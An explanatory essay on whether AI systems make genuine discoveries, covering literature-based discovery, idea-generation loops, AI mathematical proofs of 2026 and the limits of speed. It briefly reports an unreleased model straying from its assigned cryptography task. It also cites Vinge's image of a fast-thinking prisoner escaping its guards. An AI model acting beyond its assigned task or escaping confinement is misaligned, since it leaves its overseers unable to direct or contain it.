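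Others had already reported the direct link. In *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries* (2011), Swanson describes a German doctor, H. Vosgerau, who reported in 1973 that magnesium injections had quickly ended migraine attacks in ten patients. An earlier author had claimed the same in six sentences of a 1967 book on magnesium. Other researchers cited Vosgerau's article only twice in fifteen years. In 1987 it was still the only article in Medline, the main medical database, with both "migraine" and "magnesium" in its title.

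Swanson's paper seems to have revived interest in Vosgerau's article and two papers from 1985. The three had received two citations in total before 1988. Over the next ten years, about 57 articles cited them, and all but two of those also cited Swanson. Swanson guessed that doctors had ignored Vosgerau because nobody in 1973 knew how magnesium could affect migraine. The eleven links gave doctors reasons to take Vosgerau's report on ten patients seriously.

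Controlled trials of magnesium for preventing migraine have had mixed results. *Dietary Modulation of Migraine* lists two from 1996, each lasting 12 weeks. In one, with 81 adults, attacks became 41.6% less frequent with magnesium and 15.8% less frequent with a placebo. In the other, with 69 patients, 28.6% of those on magnesium improved by at least half, compared with 29.4% of those on the placebo. Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Nutritional supplements for migraine prevention*, combined 14 trials of various supplements. They estimated that magnesium prevents 0.82 attacks a month, but the plausible range ran from 2.03 fewer attacks to 0.13 more. Magnesium significantly reduced the severity of attacks, by 3.56 points on a ten-point scale, but this estimate was also very uncertain (0.52 to 6.50 points).

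Dominguez, Veronese and colleagues (2025) are more favourable in *Magnesium and Migraine*, concluding that magnesium works for both treatment and prevention. Given the conflicting trials, it probably helps some patients, but nobody has established how many or how much. Testing the link, which Swanson proposed from library research alone, has taken decades.

### Searching the literature by computer

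Swanson and his colleague Neil Smalheiser later wrote a program called Arrowsmith to do part of this work. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* (Bekhuis, 2006) describes two ways to use it. A researcher who already suspects that magnesium affects migraine can ask for terms that appear in both the magnesium articles and the migraine articles, then judge which suggest a real mechanism. A researcher who starts with only migraine can ask for candidate substances, which is much harder because the program has to suggest what to look at.

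Indirect links are so common that it is hard to pick out the few that mean something. Wren built a network of about 113,000 genes, diseases, drugs and other items, linking two items if they appeared together in any of 12.9 million Medline records. Most items are linked to something very common, such as blood, which is linked to nearly everything else, so almost any two items have an indirect connection.

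When Wren ranked items by how many links they shared with the starting disease, magnesium came 166th for migraine and fish oil 1,025th for Raynaud's. The top of such a list is full of general terms such as "blood" and "females". A score that gave more weight to pairs of terms that appeared together more often than chance would predict brought up specific items such as migraine drugs, and was much better at recovering important known links. But it moved magnesium down to 458th and fish oil to 1,512th. A score that works well for established links may be a poor guide to neglected ones, which have had less research. Even the original ranks may overstate how well the method would have done before Swanson's discoveries, because Wren's records ran to 2003 and included work that Swanson had inspired.

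Later programs did better in tests. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* describes one that used only records from before 1988 and ranked magnesium first for migraine under some of its settings. But its designers knew the answer they were looking for. Bekhuis found that developers nearly always tested their programs by trying to reproduce Swanson's discoveries, because there was no other agreed standard. A program can pass that test without finding anything new. *EpiphaNet* cites evidence that Swanson's ideas had caught on among information scientists but had made little headway among medical researchers.

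Language models have revived the approach. In February 2025 Google announced its AI co-scientist, in which several copies of a Gemini model propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Within two days, it gave as its top answer the explanation his laboratory had spent years establishing and hadn't yet published, that the DNA uses tails from different viruses. Penadés later told New Scientist that all the necessary information had already been published, but in separate pieces. One of those pieces, a 2023 paper from his own group, had described the use of viral tails, so the system had less to work out than early reports suggested.

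In May 2025 the nonprofit FutureHouse described Robin, a system that reads papers, proposes experiments and analyses the results. Robin suggested that ripasudil, a Japanese glaucoma drug, might treat dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Laboratory tests showed that the drug helped retinal cells clear away debris, as Robin had predicted. Robin went further than Swanson's method by using new experimental results to choose its next suggestion. But results from cells in a dish are much weaker evidence than the 1989 fish-oil trial, which was itself inconclusive.

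### Patel's question

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why language models had memorized nearly all of human knowledge and yet hadn't made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". As quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question*, he thought that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorized so much would notice that two things cause the same symptom, and that this pointed to a cure. His premise that models had discovered nothing seemed sound in early 2025, but AI systems have since proved mathematical results that nobody had proved before. It is still worth asking why models held so much knowledge for years before they found anything new in it.

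Patel's comparison is hard to test, because no person has ever memorized that much. The evidence from people who have memorized less isn't encouraging. Many doctors who treated migraine must have known something about magnesium, but for fifteen years almost none of them followed up a published report connecting the two.

Tyler Cowen, an economist who writes for Marginal Revolution, joked in 2023 that models had probably made such connections and that "we just haven't asked them". He later said this was less clear. The joke is partly true, since Penadés got a useful answer by asking. But anyone who asks a model whether magnesium affects migraine has already picked out the two things to connect, which is the hard part. Cowen's explanation also depends on people recognising a good answer when they get one. A chatbot could have suggested a real cure in 2023, but without a trial it would have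 looked like any other speculation.

In *LLM Daydreaming*, the essayist Gwern Branwen proposes two other explanations. A model's weights don't change as it works, so it can't learn from its own attempts. He compares the model to a person who can't form new memories, and says he knows of no such person who has produced a major new idea. Models also do nothing between prompts, while people's minds wander, and an idea may come to them long after they stop working on a problem.

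The comparison with amnesia is weak evidence. Amnesia and major new ideas are both rare, so we wouldn't expect to find them in the same person even if amnesia made no difference. A model can also keep notes without changing its weights. GPT-6 Astra did much better on the ARC-AGI-3 games when the software around it kept its earlier reasoning. This supports Branwen's view that memory of past attempts matters, but it also means that frozen weights needn't prevent a model from building on those attempts.

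Branwen proposes a background loop as a substitute for the wandering mind. The software picks two stored facts or passages at random and asks a model to find a connection between them that isn't obvious. A second model acts as critic and scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The software stores high-scoring ideas and can later pair them with other stored items. The loop needs only pairs, because it can build a useful combination of three facts by storing two as one idea and adding the third later. The method relies on criticism being easier than invention. For example, most people can laugh at a pun they couldn't have made up.

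Branwen expects nearly all the pairs to be worthless. He guesses that the loop could make a model up to 20 times as expensive to run, and few ordinary users would pay that much for an occasional insight. AI companies might still run the loop themselves and train cheaper models on the results.

Software could easily send a model a new pair every second. If models lacked discoveries only because they never thought unprompted, such a program should have fixed the problem quickly. The loop automates what Cowen said nobody had done, and it will succeed only if the critic can pick out the good ideas.

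Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thinks the problem lies in what developers train models to do. In *The Einstein AI model*, he says he was an excellent student but a mediocre researcher because he found it hard to question what he had learned. He sees the same fault in language models, which he says fill the gaps between things people already know. Copernicus proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun when every authority said otherwise, which a model trained to agree with its sources is unlikely to do. Wolf told Fortune (2025) that mastering Go is impressive, but inventing such a game is a bigger challenge.

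Wolf's explanation fits Copernicus much better than it fits the link between magnesium and migraine. No textbook contradicted that link, so nobody had to challenge an authority to propose it. Proposing it meant filling a gap, which Wolf says models do well. If models weren't finding such links, the reason can't be that they stick too closely to accepted opinion.

Wolf expected AI to produce elegant proofs soon and said they wouldn't count as the breakthroughs he meant, so the newer mathematical proofs don't refute him. He suggests testing a model on a recent discovery that its training text doesn't cover, to see whether it starts asking the right questions. Bekhuis had proposed a similar test for literature-based discovery, using only articles published before a known finding. Such a test would avoid the problem of developers reproducing Swanson's cases, provided they didn't tune the system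 until it produced the known answer.

### Knowledge that models hold but don't use

A fourth explanation is that models know the relevant facts but don't use them. Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested this with patents in *The Missing vs. Unused Knowledge Hypothesis for Language Model Bottlenecks*. They chose pairs of patents with very similar wording and asked models whether the two described the same invention. The right answer was always no, because the US patent office had granted each one separately.

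Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrongly said yes for about 70% of the pairs. The researchers then had it write six questions about each patent, such as what a component does or what problem the invention solves. They compared three kinds of help, on 5,000 pairs:

- The questions alone reduced errors a little.
- The questions with the model's own answers reduced them much more.
- Answers drawn from scientific papers reduced them further, but this last gain was smaller than the one from the model's own answers.

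The model's own answers contained no outside information, so the researchers conclude that it already had most of the knowledge it needed but had failed to use it.

Another possible explanation is that the extra text only made the model more likely to answer no. That would have raised its score even if it understood the patents no better, because the right answer was always no. Twelve questions and answers about the details of two inventions might have this effect simply by drawing attention to differences. The researchers had found that some models tend to answer yes, or no, however the question is worded. If the main experiment had included pairs that described the same invention, it would have shown whether the extra text improved the model's judgment or only increased how often it answered no.

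The small gain from scientific papers is also ambiguous. The model may have already learned their contents in training, or the search may have often failed to find the right passage. The experiment also provides little evidence about large models, since Llama's versions with 70 billion and 405 billion weights did well without help.

Detkov and colleagues provide better evidence that models can fail to use the facts they have stored. Their models often failed to combine two facts from memory but had no trouble when the prompt stated both. A model might therefore have stored the facts that magnesium suppresses spreading depression and that spreading depression is involved in migraine, yet never connect them until a prompt states both. A person or program still has to choose which two facts to include.

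### Half a trillion pairs

Suppose a program considers every possible pair of concepts. The US National Library of Medicine's catalogue of biomedical concepts had more than a million entries by 2006, according to Bekhuis. A million concepts form 1,000,000 × 999,999 / 2 pairs, or about 5 × 10¹¹. Nobody knows how many of these would lead to a valuable discovery, so suppose 10,000 would. Suppose also that a critic recognises 90% of the valuable pairs and wrongly passes 0.1% of the others.

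The critic then passes 9,000 valuable pairs and 500 million worthless ones, or more than 55,000 pairs for every valuable one. If a million pairs were valuable instead of 10,000, it would still pass more than 550 for every valuable one.

A large AI company could afford to generate the ideas. If a model uses 1,000 tokens to consider each pair and a million tokens cost a dollar, the whole search costs $500 million. But if an expert then spends ten minutes on each lead that the critic passes, reading them all takes about 42,000 years of full-time work, not counting any experiments.

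A better critic would help a lot. For half the leads to be real, it could wrongly pass only about 2 worthless pairs in every 100 million. Several checks in a row could reach that error rate if each is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently of the others.

| Checks | Valuable pairs left | Worthless pairs left | Leads per real find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 500 billion | 50 million |
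| 1 | 9,000 | 500 million | 55,600 |
| 2 | 8,100 | 500,000 | 63 |
| 3 | 7,290 | 500 | 1.1 |

Three critics built on similar language models would get nowhere near the result in the last row. They were trained on much the same text, so if one rates an idea as plausible, the others probably will too. Checks that draw on different evidence are more likely to catch different mistakes. A second check might search hospital records for signs that patients who happened to take a drug did better, and a third might test the drug on cells.

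Narrowing the search also helps. Swanson considered only substances that might influence diseases, which left 32,726 substances and 9,284 diseases, or about 304 million pairs, roughly 1,600 times fewer than half a trillion. Starting with one disease narrows the search much further, and an expert could work through a list like Wren's to reach magnesium in 166th place. But a narrower search misses valuable pairs outside the chosen area. Branwen worries that the most distant pairs may be the most important, in which case narrowing would discard what the loop is meant to find.

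The absence of earlier work on a pair of topics does little to show that the pair holds a neglected discovery. In a pilot study, Swanson combined 18 substances with 47 diseases, mostly chosen at random, and searched Medline for titles or subject headings that mentioned both. He found nothing for 789 of the 846 combinations, presumably in most cases because there was nothing to report.

Doubling the number of concepts in memory adds material for discoveries, but it also quadruples the number of pairs to check. Branwen cites a model by the economist Charles Jones in which combining ideas can keep producing innovations even after people have used up the easiest ones. A system with a poor critic would benefit little, because it would also combine the false ideas it had stored with others.

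How much a system can discover by combining known facts therefore depends heavily on how easily it can test the results. A proof checker can reject a faulty formal proof in seconds, so a mathematical search can still succeed despite an enormous number of false leads. A trial of a migraine treatment takes months and needs dozens of patients, so testing even 63 leads for every real find would be expensive.

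## Whether AI systems solve new problems or recombine known ideas

Because proofs are easy to check, a system that combines known ideas should get further in mathematics than in medicine. De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* describes how far AI systems got in mathematics in 2026. In May an AI system disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. In September OpenAI released a proof settling the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hundreds of other results followed in October, and on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Navier-Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis were two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of the seven.

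The models couldn't have retrieved these answers, because nobody had found them yet. But mathematicians disagree about whether the proofs contain new ideas or combine old ones. To judge that, we need to look at where the ideas in particular proofs came from.

### Points exactly one unit apart

If we place n points on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. A square grid with a spacing of one fifth of a unit gives about 6n. Two of its points are one unit apart if they are five steps apart along a row or column, or three steps apart in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each point away from the edge therefore has 12 partners, and each pair is shared by two points.

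Other spacings give still more partners, but the number grows extremely slowly. The best grids give about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant, so the exponent approaches 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement does much better.

OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The model's arrangements of n points have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs exactly one unit apart for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed, in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), that δ can be 0.014. The gain is small, since n^0.014 doesn't reach 10 until n is about 10⁷¹, but any fixed δ above zero refutes the conjecture.

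Erdős's grids work because of the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. In this system, 5 factors into (2 + i)(2 − i), and different choices among such factors give different steps of the same length. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number systems from algebraic number theory, which have richer symmetries and so give more steps of length one. To show that suitable systems exist, it used a theory that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich published in 1964.

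OpenAI's staff had given the model a collection of Erdős problems as a test. The model, which was general-purpose and had no special training or search software for mathematics, found the whole argument, and outside mathematicians checked it. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) then gave a shorter and somewhat more general version. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), related techniques solved other important problems within days. *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026), which cites the shorter proof, refutes another well-known conjecture, that a set of numbers can't have both few distinct sums and few distinct products.

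Arul Shankar, one of the mathematicians who wrote the shorter version, said that current models are "capable of having original ingenious ideas". Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, was more modest, telling Scientific American in *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". His remark is somewhat more credible because OpenAI would have gained from a stronger claim. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto attributed the model's advantage partly to stamina. He said it can try every known method and keep working through difficult arguments longer than a mathematician could, without being overwhelmed.

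Shankar and Bubeck may agree on the facts, which are that the model applied old number theory to this problem for the first time. In the six decades after Golod and Shafarevich's paper, apparently nobody could tell that the theory applied to points on a flat surface. The model therefore solved a novel problem by the definition given earlier.

Several of the experts OpenAI consulted also said that a proof that Erdős was right would have been much richer mathematically. A counterexample needs only one construction that works, while a proof has to rule out every arrangement, which usually takes new insights that are useful elsewhere. But Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) reports that Daniel Litt, also at Toronto, said the counterexample was the first result an AI had produced on its own that he found exciting in itself.

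### Three numbers that add up to zero

The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Trying every combination of three takes on the order of n³ steps, but a standard method takes about n². A related problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of places on a map of n places, and the textbook methods take about n³ steps. Decades of work had produced only slight improvements on either, and many computer scientists came to believe that nobody could lower the exponents 2 and 3.

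In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch published notes he had written two years earlier on why he believed this. His reasons were that many people had tried and failed and that it was his opinion, though he wished he had a better reason.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refute both beliefs in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, with algorithms that take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP. Even ignoring its enormous fixed overhead, the 3SUM algorithm isn't twice as fast as the old method until the list has about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. The result matters because researchers had used the two beliefs as evidence that many other problems had no faster algorithms either.

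The new method is for multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose one matrix has N rows and 10,000 columns, and another has 10,000 rows and N columns, where N is vastly larger than 10,000. Their product has N² entries, and each takes 10,000 multiplications to compute directly. If we want only one entry in a hundred, computing them one by one takes 100N² multiplications. A method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 computes the whole product in slightly more than N² steps, but most of the work goes into entries we don't want. The new method takes about 0.56N² steps, again ignoring fixed overhead.

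Coppersmith's method repeatedly applies an algebraic identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981, which splits the calculation into a branching tree of smaller ones. The new algorithm follows only the branches that lead to wanted entries. Most branches contribute to many entries, so skipping the rest might have saved little, and the proof has to show that enough branches are unnecessary. Researchers had already published proofs that a fast way to solve this kind of matrix problem would also solve 3SUM and shortest paths faster. They meant this as evidence that the matrix problem was hard, but their proofs also show how to use the new algorithm to speed up the other two problems.

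An Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to check and improve cryptographic constructions. Claude found this algorithm instead, writing 16 million tokens without human input. Anthropic gave the algorithm to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who simplified it, extended it to further problems and connected it to earlier research. An Anthropic model then verified the main results in Lean.

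The idea of following only the necessary branches wasn't entirely new. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried it with other identities and failed. Vassilevska Williams had also suggested it to her students years earlier, and one of them, Shyan Akmal, had described his unsuccessful attempts in unpublished notes.

After seeing Claude's proof, Vassilevska Williams gave these notes to two public models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, along with Coppersmith's paper and a paper containing a related conjecture. Each model refuted the conjecture on its only attempt, one in 20 minutes and the other in 27. With one more prompt, each found the algorithm that leads to the 3SUM result. She then left out the notes, and each model failed in all three of its attempts at the conjecture.

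She concluded that her group had been about an hour of Claude's time away from the discovery, and that the credit belongs to the whole field. The test supports her claim about how close they were, but it also suggests that finding the approach in the notes was the hard part, since the public models couldn't find it even when told which of Coppersmith's papers to use. The unreleased model did find it, presumably without seeing the private notes. However, six failures aren't much evidence, and the unreleased model may have succeeded partly because it searched for much longer.

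Gasarch had believed the old exponents were final mainly because many people had failed to lower them, which turned out to be a weak reason. Vassilevska Williams's group had stopped one paper before reaching an identity that worked. Later in October, OpenAI refuted a third belief of this kind, the exponential-time hypothesis, under which the time needed to solve a standard logic problem must grow exponentially with the number of variables. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs. Gasarch now suggests conjecturing that 3SUM needs at least n^1.5 steps, until an AI system finds a faster method.

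### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many primes are below any number x. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the error in this estimate never grows much faster than the square root of x. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the estimate is off by about 38,000, well below the square root of a trillion, which is a million.

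In August Anthropic announced that Claude, asked to settle the hypothesis, had reached a lesser result about the same mathematics. The paper, Claude (2026), lists the model as its author and credits Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. In October an AI system proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which sets a looser limit on the error. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts had already worked through this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs.

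The full proof builds on a method that the Soviet mathematician Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 for a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov wanted to show that certain equations have few solutions. Suppose we construct a polynomial of degree 100 that equals zero at every solution. It has at most 100 zeros, so there are at most 100 solutions. If the polynomial is so flat at each solution that each one counts as ten zeros, there are at most ten solutions. We measure this flatness by differentiating the polynomial, but there is no obvious way to differentiate whole numbers.

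*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes how he and Claude got around this. Alpöge had been trying to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and had found the right place to apply them to the real problem. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude's most surprising suggestion concerned theta lifts, a known operation that turns functions with one type of symmetry into functions with another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X theta lifts, each of which partly plays the role that flatness plays in Stepanov's method.

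The organisations behind Lean and its main library have confirmed that the proof is correct, but Alpöge released it only as millions of lines of Lean code. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he first said a written version would take more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and the real figure was 60,000. For now, we mostly have to rely on Alpöge's account of who contributed what. He had a professional reason to claim the best ideas for himself and, as an Anthropic employee, a commercial reason to credit them to Claude.

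De Toffoli and Duede deny that this is a proof, because they think a proof has to be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. Their complaint about 60,000 unreadable pages is reasonable, since mathematicians want to know why a statement is true as well as whether it is. But it would be strange to say the Riemann hypothesis is still unproved when anyone can now safely use it to prove other things. Alpöge also expects others to simplify the proof massively, and if they do, it would be odd to say it became a proof only then.

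The complaint applies much less to results that people have already worked through and understood. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the list of Erdős problems, asks whether each AI proof has taught us something new about the problem. For the unit distance result, his answer was "a moderated yes", because the proof showed that number theory is more relevant to such questions than anyone had suspected.

### Progress on 372 problems out of about 4,000

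Famous results don't show how often models fail. According to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October that solved or made progress on 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had given about 4,000 problems to the unreleased model that produced them, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9.3% of the problems it was given.

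This rate is hard to compare with that of human mathematicians, who choose problems they think they can solve and seldom publish their failures. Some problems are open because few people have tried them, and progress can mean much less than a solution. Still, the model made progress on roughly one in eleven unsolved problems.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. *... and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026) found that about 45% of the manuscripts came with code that a computer can check, which leaves nearly 400 for people to check by hand.

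Failing at nine tasks out of ten would be unacceptable in most jobs, but in mathematics the failures mostly waste computing time, provided that a person or a program filters them out. A low success rate does raise the suspicion that the famous problems AI systems have solved were the ones that happened to suit them. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks this doubt was reasonable until November. He argues that the Riemann hypothesis is different because people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as a sign of very powerful AI. This is a good answer for that one result, but it isn't evidence of how well the same system would do on a problem chosen at random.

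### Are recombinations discoveries?

The argument that AI systems haven't discovered anything in mathematics goes roughly like this:

1. The proofs use only ideas and techniques that already existed.
2. Putting existing ideas and techniques together is recombination.
3. Recombination isn't discovery.
4. So the proofs aren't discoveries.

The proofs vary in how much they rely on existing ideas. The unit distance proof uses almost nothing else, as Bubeck's remark suggests. For the 3SUM result, Schönhage's identity, Coppersmith's method and the links to other problems had already been published, but the way of skipping branches and the proof that it saves enough work had not. Alpöge says that one of the two ideas he and Claude started from was new, and the chain of theta lifts also seems to be new.

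Whether a proof counts as new or as recombination also depends on how finely we divide it. Lean breaks every proof into applications of a few basic rules, so at that level all mathematics is recombination, including everything people have proved. To argue that the AI results are recombination but some human results are new, we would have to use larger units, such as named methods or theories.

Much human discovery recombines existing methods and results. In 2013 the mathematician Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. He combined a method that three other mathematicians had developed in the 2000s with an adapted version of older estimates of how primes are spread out. Experts already knew that a slightly stronger estimate would be enough, but they hadn't managed to prove one that worked. Zhang's proof was still a discovery, so recombining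 known ideas can be a form of discovery.

This reply doesn't imply that every recombination is a discovery. A model that writes a sonnet about tax law combines two things that are rarely combined, but it discovers nothing about either. Zhang's achievement was to find a combination of techniques that settled an important question and to adapt them to work together. If mathematics has 10,000 techniques and a proof needs five of them, there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ possible sets, and most of the work of adapting the techniques to one another comes after choosing a set. A system that picked sets at random wouldn't make progress on 9% of open problems.

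Someone who finds the AI results unoriginal could argue more narrowly that the greatest discoveries introduce new ideas instead of combining existing ones. Around 1830, Évariste Galois studied the symmetries among the solutions of polynomial equations to work out which equations have solutions that a formula can express. His work became the basis of group theory, which mathematicians now use in almost every part of mathematics. Boden would call this transformational creativity. The unit distance and 3SUM results aren't discoveries of this kind, since one applies an existing theory in a new area and the other improves an existing method.

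The narrower claim is probably right about those two results, but the same standard would exclude almost everything professional mathematicians publish. The claim may also be wrong about the Riemann hypothesis. If chains of theta lifts prove useful for many other problems, mathematicians may see them as the start of a new theory. They can't judge that until someone extracts the idea from the Lean code.

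### Zahavy's argument that language models can't jump

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a related argument about science in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). He accepts that language models can do induction and deduction, but denies that they can do abduction, which means inventing a hypothesis that explains what we observe. Suppose a gardener finds holes in her lettuces every morning. By induction, she expects more holes tomorrow. By abduction, she suspects slugs, although she has never seen one in the garden. By deduction, she works out that if slugs are responsible, a barrier they can't cross should protect the lettuces.

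His main example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. Einstein started from the idea that a person in free fall wouldn't feel their own weight, and eventually concluded that gravity is the curvature of space and time. In a 1952 letter to his friend Maurice Solovine, he wrote that the path from experience to a theory's basic principles is intuitive, not logical.

The argument has two main premises. One is that theories like Einstein's start from a hypothesis that nobody could get by extending patterns in the data or by deducing consequences from accepted principles. The other is that language models can only do those two things. Together they imply that a language model couldn't have come up with general relativity.

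The mathematical results don't affect the premise about how great theories start. The Riemann hypothesis is a statement about numbers, so proving it doesn't explain any observation.

They do cast doubt on the premise about what language models can do. Checking a proof is deduction, but finding one also requires guessing, because the rules of logic allow endless next steps without indicating which to take. The solver has to guess that a different number system would give more unit distances, or that a chain of theta lifts could replace flatness, and then find out whether the guess works. This is very similar to suspecting slugs, since in both cases the solver proposes something that, if true, would explain the result. A model that makes such guesses in mathematics may still be unable to make them about the physical world, where the evidence is messier and checking takes longer. But it is doing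 something that neither "induction" nor "deduction" describes well.

A theoretical physics result from early 2026 fits Zahavy's account better. In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) studied collisions between gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. The physicists had worked out complicated formulas by hand for up to six gluons. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 simplified them, found a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons, which another OpenAI model then proved. Zahavy could accept both steps, since proposing the formula was induction and proving it was deduction.

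Zahavy's claim is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis about bacterial DNA that Google's AI co-scientist gave José Penadés, because that hypothesis explained an observation, even if an earlier paper had supplied part of the answer. Zahavy could reply that this explanation stayed within accepted biology, while Einstein's changed what physicists meant by gravity. His claim would then cover only the rarest hypotheses. Physicists have produced perhaps a handful of these in a century, so language models' failure to produce one in a few years is weak evidence that they can't.

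### An automated laboratory

In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described a laboratory in which GPT-5 designed experiments and robots carried them out. The aim was to lower the cost of making proteins with the contents of broken-open cells instead of living ones. GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients, the robots measured how much protein each produced, and GPT-5 used the results to choose the next mixtures. After six rounds and about 36,000 mixtures, a test protein cost $422 per gram to make, 40% less than the $698 per gram of the best earlier recipe. People still prepared and loaded the materials.

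This result is useful, and GPT-5 couldn't have looked it up, because nobody had tested those mixtures. But it is much less original than the unit distance proof, since GPT-5 was adjusting which ingredients went into a familiar kind of recipe and how much of each, and didn't have to explain why the best one worked. GPT-5 also had an advantage unusual in biology, because the robots could test thousands of mixtures and give each a clear score.

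### Work that is hard to check

Many tasks don't have a clear score. None of the models that Hong tested on Epoch AI's own work met its standard for employees. When people graded the results against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about level on Epoch AI's index of standard benchmarks. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

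The same habits do less damage in mathematics, where a proof that reuses old ideas is still a proof, as the unit distance result shows. Lean also returns an error message when a first attempt fails, which prompts the model to try again. With a research report, the model has to detect a dull idea or a buried main finding without such a message. Hong found that models are bad at this, preferring their own work to better work by people. Asking such a model for ten drafts wouldn't help much if it also had to choose the best one.

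*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between how well AI systems do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Part of the reason is probably that developers use verifiers in training. Verifiers also add to the gap after training, because people can use them to discard bad answers. OpenAI could publish progress on 372 problems and leave out the thousands of failures, but a manager who asks for one strategy memo gets whatever the model writes.

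Epoch AI's tests are limited evidence of how wide the gap is between models' performance on checkable tasks and on tasks that are hard to score. They cover the work of one organisation, which also set the standard and graded the results. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre, so the models weren't weak on every task. Kinniment and colleagues at METR also found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks, but the gap can still grow if models improve faster on checkable ones.

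Choosing what to work on is open-ended even in mathematics. OpenAI's staff picked the Erdős problems, and Alpöge decided to pursue the Riemann hypothesis and chose the approach. The 3SUM result is a partial exception, because nobody had asked Claude for it, but it is only one case. Anthropic hasn't said how many other sessions departed from their assigned task and found nothing.

People may be able to narrow the gap without waiting for models to develop better judgment. Lean lets a computer referee proofs, a job that used to take experts months or years. Ginkgo's robots did something similar for protein recipes. Judging one of Epoch AI's reports seems much harder to automate, because the report's value depends on whether it tells readers something important that they didn't already know.

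## Whether a faster mind can match a better one: the arguments

AI systems finish many tasks several times faster than people, and better hardware can widen that lead without improving their judgment. Whether speed can make up for weaker judgment depends on how much a mind's answers improve with more time to think. Let q(t) be the quality of the best answer a mind can give after thinking for time t. If the mind runs s times faster, its answer by the same deadline has quality q(st). A chess player usually finds better moves in an hour than in a minute, so extra speed would help. But if q levels off below the quality a better mind can reach, more speed won't let the faster mind match it.

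### Vinge's dog

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, described a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards. One hour for the guards is 114 years for the prisoner, who would almost certainly find a way out. Vinge called a mind that differs from ours only in speed "weakly superhuman". He thought strong superhumanity would take "more than cranking up the clock speed", though he found it hard to say what. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life.

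The example suggests that q can level off early. A dog can learn commands, but no amount of practice seems to teach it algebra. This is weaker evidence about people because, unlike dogs, they can use language and writing to build on what they learned before, so their answers could keep improving for much longer.

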